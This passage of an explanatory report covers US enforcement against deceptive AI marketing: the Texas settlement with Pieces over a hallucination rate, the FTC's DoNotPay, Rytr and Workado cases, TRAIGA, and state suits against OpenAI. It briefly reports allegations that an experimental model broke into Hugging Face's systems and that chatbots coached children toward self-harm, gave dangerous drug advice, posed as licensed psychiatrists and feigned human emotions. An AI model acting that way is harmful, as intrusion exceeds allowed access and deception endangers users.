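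Rachel Snyder Good of the law firm Epstein Becker & Green told the trade publication Inside Health Policy that the settlement showed the need for "a reliable place" where sellers and users of health-care AI could test these tools periodically. Lawyers also told the publication that the case could encourage policymakers to push for a network of AI assurance laboratories to screen such products. A laboratory could apply one severity scale to competing products, which would give a phrase like "industry leading" some meaning, and could pool summaries from many hospitals to reach the necessary sample size.

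It is unclear whether a hospital can now send a summarizing tool to such a laboratory. No laboratory appears to have published a severe hallucination rate for Pieces' software. Some health-care organizations do their own screening, and Fox noted that the Mayo Clinic Platform had developed a risk classification to qualify algorithms before outside use. But that is not a shared standard for counting errors in summaries. In April 2026, Bednarczyk and colleagues still described structured methods for assessing the safety risks of AI-written clinical summaries as "limited". A new laboratory would first have to define a severe error and persuade competing companies to accept the definition.

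## Whether more enforcement against AI marketing followed

McDermott Will & Emery predicted that the Pieces settlement was "likely the first of many" enforcement actions against AI developers by state regulators and other authorities. A week after Texas announced the settlement, the FTC announced five AI cases under the name Operation AI Comply. In *Rytr and Pieces Settlements Signal New Age of AI Enforcement*, an article for the AI-governance software company Enzai, Var Shankar found the Texas announcement more surprising than the FTC's because the FTC had been at the forefront of AI enforcement for some time. He took the Texas announcement as a sign that states were increasingly willing to act against deceptive AI claims.

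Regulators have since brought many cases against AI companies, so the general prediction of more enforcement was right. But few of those cases concern how well a product works, and no state appears to have brought another case over an advertised accuracy figure. The most similar later case is a federal one.

### Pieces and the FTC's cases

Mintz's *FTC Launches Operation AI Comply* (2024) sorts the five companies into one that promised AI legal services, one that dealt in AI-generated reviews, and three that used excitement about AI to sell bogus business schemes. The table compares them with Pieces and Workado, a company the FTC pursued in 2025.

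| Company | Claim or product at issue | Buyers | Alleged fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces (Texas) | Severe hallucination rate under 1 per 100,000 | Hospitals | Figure "likely inaccurate" | Assurance, no payment |
| DoNotPay | Chatbot with a human lawyer's expertise | General public | No testing behind the claim | Final order, January 2025 |
| Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine | AI-themed business opportunities | People hoping to earn money | False promises of large earnings | Permanent bans in the first two cases, 2025 |
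| Rytr | Tool that could write customer reviews | Subscribers who wanted written content | Users could post fake reviews | Order of December 2024, set aside a year later |
| Workado | AI detector "98 percent" accurate | General public | 53% accuracy in independent tests | Final order, August 2025 |

DoNotPay is the closest of the original five to Pieces. Both companies told buyers that their software did skilled professional work to a high standard, and DoNotPay advertised its product as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024), a notice from a privacy advocacy group, the FTC faulted DoNotPay for failing to test its chatbot. An agency that argues a company did not test its product does not have to measure the product's performance. Texas could not have used that argument so easily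 against Pieces, which had a testing method and gave investigators its calculations. The state would have had to show that the testing was inadequate or the result wrong.

The three business schemes have little in common with Pieces beyond the mention of AI. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* quotes FTC staff calling them "oldies but not-so-goodies", and Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) places them and DoNotPay within the agency's ordinary work against deceptive marketing. An August 2025 update to Werner's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (2024) reports that the FTC obtained permanent bans against Ascend Ecom and Ecommerce Empire Builders, whose operators may no longer market business opportunities and must hand over assets to compensate customers.

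### Why the FTC reversed the Rytr order

The Rytr case is the least like Pieces, because the FTC objected to what customers might do with the product, not to the company's claims about it. Rytr sells a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from little input. The FTC alleged that the reviews often contained specific details the user had not supplied, and that Rytr had therefore given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. Under that doctrine, a company that gives others a tool for deception is itself liable.

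Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. In Shankar's summary, they argued that the complaint identified no false review that anyone had posted, stretched the doctrine dramatically, and took no account of the product's benefits to consumers. Ferguson wrote that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers. The majority had some evidence of misuse, since Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. It is hard to imagine an honest reason for one person to need thousands of reviews, but the FTC still had to infer that someone had published them.

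The dissenters' view became the agency's position after Ferguson became chairman. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the order aside in full by a vote of 2–0, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception:

- The supplier wrote the deceptive marketing material.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
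- The supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to deceive.

The Commission concluded that the complaint described none of them. It also rejected a second charge, unfairness, because the complaint did not show a likely substantial injury to consumers or weigh that injury against the tool's benefits. Hogan Lovells inferred in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* that the agency would now require evidence of consumer harm before using its unfairness authority.

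This reasoning would not have helped Pieces, which wrote its own advertisements. In the same document, the FTC cited the DoNotPay order as an example of cases it would keep bringing, and it repeated in its press release that it would pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. Like the Pieces settlement, the reversal was never contested in court, so it shows the current commissioners' policy more than it settles the law.

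### Workado's 98 percent

The FTC's case against Workado, like the Pieces case, concerned an advertised accuracy figure. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025) notice, the company claimed over 98 percent accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content, about the same as a coin toss.

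The gap may have come from training. According to the complaint, Workado claimed to have developed the tool using material that included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Such a detector might do well on student essays but badly on most of the text its customers submitted. A hallucination rate could mislead in the same way if a company measured it on one kind of hospital note and advertised it for all kinds.

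The FTC's figure was also much easier to check. In a test of 100 texts, a detector with 98% accuracy would make about two mistakes and one with 53% accuracy would make about 47, so a small test is enough to tell them apart. Confirming an error rate as low as the one Pieces advertised takes hundreds of thousands of summaries. That difficulty may be one reason regulators have not brought more cases like Pieces, though none has said so.

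The FTC approved the final order against Workado 3–0 on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about its detectors' effectiveness when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. Texas required more of Pieces in one respect, since the terms the FTC announced do not require Workado to publish its method or hire an auditor. The federal order carries a larger penalty for a breach, up to $53,088 per violation compared with $10,000 under the Texas act.

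Neither case settled how much evidence is enough to support an AI performance claim. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring described the standards as still developing and expected them to require information about both testing and training.

### State warnings and the Texas AI act

States had begun to warn AI companies before Texas acted. The Massachusetts Attorney General issued an advisory on AI and consumer law in April 2024, five months before the Pieces announcement. An advisory explains how an office reads the law, without accusing a company or imposing a penalty. Troutman Pepper Locke's *North Carolina and Utah AGs Launch AI Task Force* (2025) lists Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Oregon and Texas as states that have given such warnings, and cites Pieces as an example of a state following through. Because the Massachusetts advisory came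 first, Pieces probably did not start the trend.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the new Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), bans developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It also bans certain sexual content and some government uses of AI. None of the prohibitions mentions a seller's claims about accuracy.

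The Attorney General alone enforces TRAIGA, except that state agencies can add sanctions against people they license. Private citizens cannot sue. The Attorney General must first notify the company in writing and wait 60 days, and he cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. The penalties depend on the kind of violation:

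- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable, or for breaking a written promise that the company has cured one
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured
- $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a violation that continues

TRAIGA's investigative powers are more relevant to the Pieces case than its prohibitions. After a complaint through the state's website, the Attorney General can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and any known limitations. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* noted that a single complaint is enough and that the state needs no probable cause. Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, observed that the documents Pieces agreed to give hospitals match the statute's list almost exactly, and advised companies to treat those documents as a baseline. However, the complaint must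 allege a TRAIGA violation, so a hospital's doubts about an advertised error rate would not be enough to trigger this process.

According to Driscoll, Texas sued no one and collected no penalties under TRAIGA in the act's first six months. He expected the state to keep using the DTPA, which does not require the proof of intent needed under TRAIGA's main prohibitions.

### What the states pursued instead

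The later state actions fall into three groups by what the state complained about. Some of them are investigations or letters and not lawsuits.

- **An advertised accuracy figure.** No state case after Pieces appears to belong here.
- **General reliability or professional ability.** Florida and Texas both included claims about ChatGPT's reliability in wider lawsuits against OpenAI in 2026. Texas also investigated Meta AI Studio and the chatbot company Character.AI for allegedly marketing chatbots to children as mental health tools. Pennsylvania's Department of State accused Character.AI of letting chatbots pose as licensed psychiatrists.
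- **Child safety, privacy and other harms.** Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached children to harm themselves. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI over an experimental model that had allegedly broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about sexual images made with its Grok chatbot.

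Most of Texas's own technology cases also belong in the last group, and several do not involve generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) lists three DTPA lawsuits filed within two weeks in May 2026. Texas accused Netflix of collecting data without consent, Meta and WhatsApp of misleading users about the privacy of their messages, and Discord of exposing children to predators. It also opened an investigation into privacy claims for Meta's AI glasses.

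The Pennsylvania case resembles DoNotPay more than Pieces, because the alleged false claim is that software holds a professional's qualifications. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026) describes the case as significant because almost every state has licensing boards that could bring a similar one. By late November 2026, Character.AI was in bankruptcy.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI deals more directly with hallucinations. Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state called ChatGPT "shockingly unreliable" despite marketing that presented it as a dependable aid, and pointed to lawyers who had filed court documents containing hallucinated material. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* also alleges that the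 company played down dangerous errors. These accuracy claims are one part of a case that is mainly about self-harm, violence and children's data.

No later state action fully resembles the Pieces settlement, though the two lawsuits against OpenAI do in part. In July 2026, Troutman Pepper Locke's lawyers advised companies to substantiate claims about AI accuracy before making them. The advice is sensible, but almost none of the state actions they described had punished a company for failing to substantiate such claims.

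### Texas v. OpenAI

Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Collin County on October 23, 2026, under the DTPA and a state law on children's online safety. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) describes the petition in detail. Texas alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the product encouraged self-harm, and that the chatbot passes itself off as having human emotions to win users' trust. The allegation closest to the Pieces case is that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability".

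One of the incidents Texas cites is about medical accuracy. The petition says a Texas teenager died in 2025 after ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, an herbal drug, with Xanax. An error like that would count as severe on almost any scale. Pieces had advertised a specific error rate, but Bot Mutiny describes no advertised error rate that the state says was false in the OpenAI case. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI had promised about reliability before it could decide whether OpenAI broke that promise.

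TRAIGA has a provision on AI that encourages self-harm, but neither count relies on it, probably because the DTPA is easier to use. Under TRAIGA, Texas would have had to give OpenAI 60 days to fix the problem and show that the company intended to encourage the harm. TRAIGA also protects a developer when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, which could have blocked claims about users who went on to commit shootings.

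The state wants far more from OpenAI than it got from Pieces. It seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, the surrender of assets, and an injunction that would bar minors in Texas from ChatGPT. OpenAI could not release a new model to Texas users until a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed its safeguards and approved the release. Pieces could choose whether to hire an auditor, who would have checked its advertising but would not have decided whether it could sell the product.

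The potential penalties are also much larger. If a court had counted one violation per hospital, Pieces would have faced at most $40,000. If a court counted one violation for each of a million ChatGPT users in Texas, a number chosen only for illustration, the maximum would be $10 billion.

OpenAI told Smalley (2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*) that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce risks. The company said it would work with Texas and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry - not just one company". The lawsuit is at an early stage, and no news outlet appears to have reported a ruling or settlement as of early December 2026.

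### Politics, differing rules and federal limits

The OpenAI suit has drawn attention to Paxton's motives. Klibanoff's Texas Tribune article *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk, whose Grok competes with ChatGPT, was backing Paxton's campaign for the U.S. Senate. Paxton sued 11 days before the November 3 election. Klibanoff also noted that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's sexual deepfakes, although California had opened an investigation. The outside lawyers on the case include Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton in his 2023 impeachment.

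Paxton's defenders can answer that Texas was not the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida had sued months earlier, and eight other states had sued that same month. Texas has also sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox. Musk owns none of these companies, and none is a company he competes with only through Grok. But the number of states is weaker support than it looks, because the states may not have reached their conclusions independently. Parts of the Florida and Texas complaints match almost word for word, including a passage alleging that OpenAI does nothing to check the age of people who use ChatGPT for free.

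The accusation of favoritism does not affect whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive, which is the question for the court. It matters more to companies judging their own risk, because careful advertising cannot reduce that risk if the state picks its targets for other reasons. Evidence of favoritism would be stronger if Texas ignored a comparable safety or accuracy claim by xAI, but no such comparison appears to be public. The accusation also fits Pieces poorly, because the company was a small local supplier of hospital software with no apparent part in the rivalry between Musk and Altman. Paxton's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to continue the OpenAI case.

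Another complaint is that companies must follow different rules in each state. The burden is fairly light for advertising, because state bans on deception resemble one another and the federal ban, and a company with good evidence for an accurate claim should be able to make that claim in any state. Court-ordered terms are a bigger problem. If Texas won its demand for approval of new models and another state obtained an evaluator with different standards, OpenAI could face conflicting decisions about the same release. Faegre Drinker's *State AGs Are Not Waiting for New Regulations* (2026) described growing tension between the federal and state approaches.

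Federal officials have tried to limit state AI laws, with mixed results. When Governor Greg Abbott signed TRAIGA in June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws. In a statement filed with the Texas bill, he told state agencies to protect their federal funding if the ban passed. The proposal was shortened to five years before the Senate dropped it, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Texas Adds New Type of State AI Law to U.S. Regulatory Mix*.

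President Trump returned to the issue on December 11, 2025, with an executive order that, according to Driscoll, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that force AI systems to alter truthful output or that require bias testing. Driscoll thought TRAIGA would probably escape challenge because it prohibits harmful conduct and does not prescribe how companies build or test their systems. The DTPA should be even safer, since it applies to every trade and does not regulate AI output. An executive order also cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges.

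States have continued to expand their enforcement. On November 17, 2026, New York's Attorney General created a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws and provide technical expertise for investigations across the office, Crowell & Moring reported. That expertise could help the office check accuracy claims like Pieces', although the unit's main task is safety. The FTC has also turned to safety, demanding documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny.
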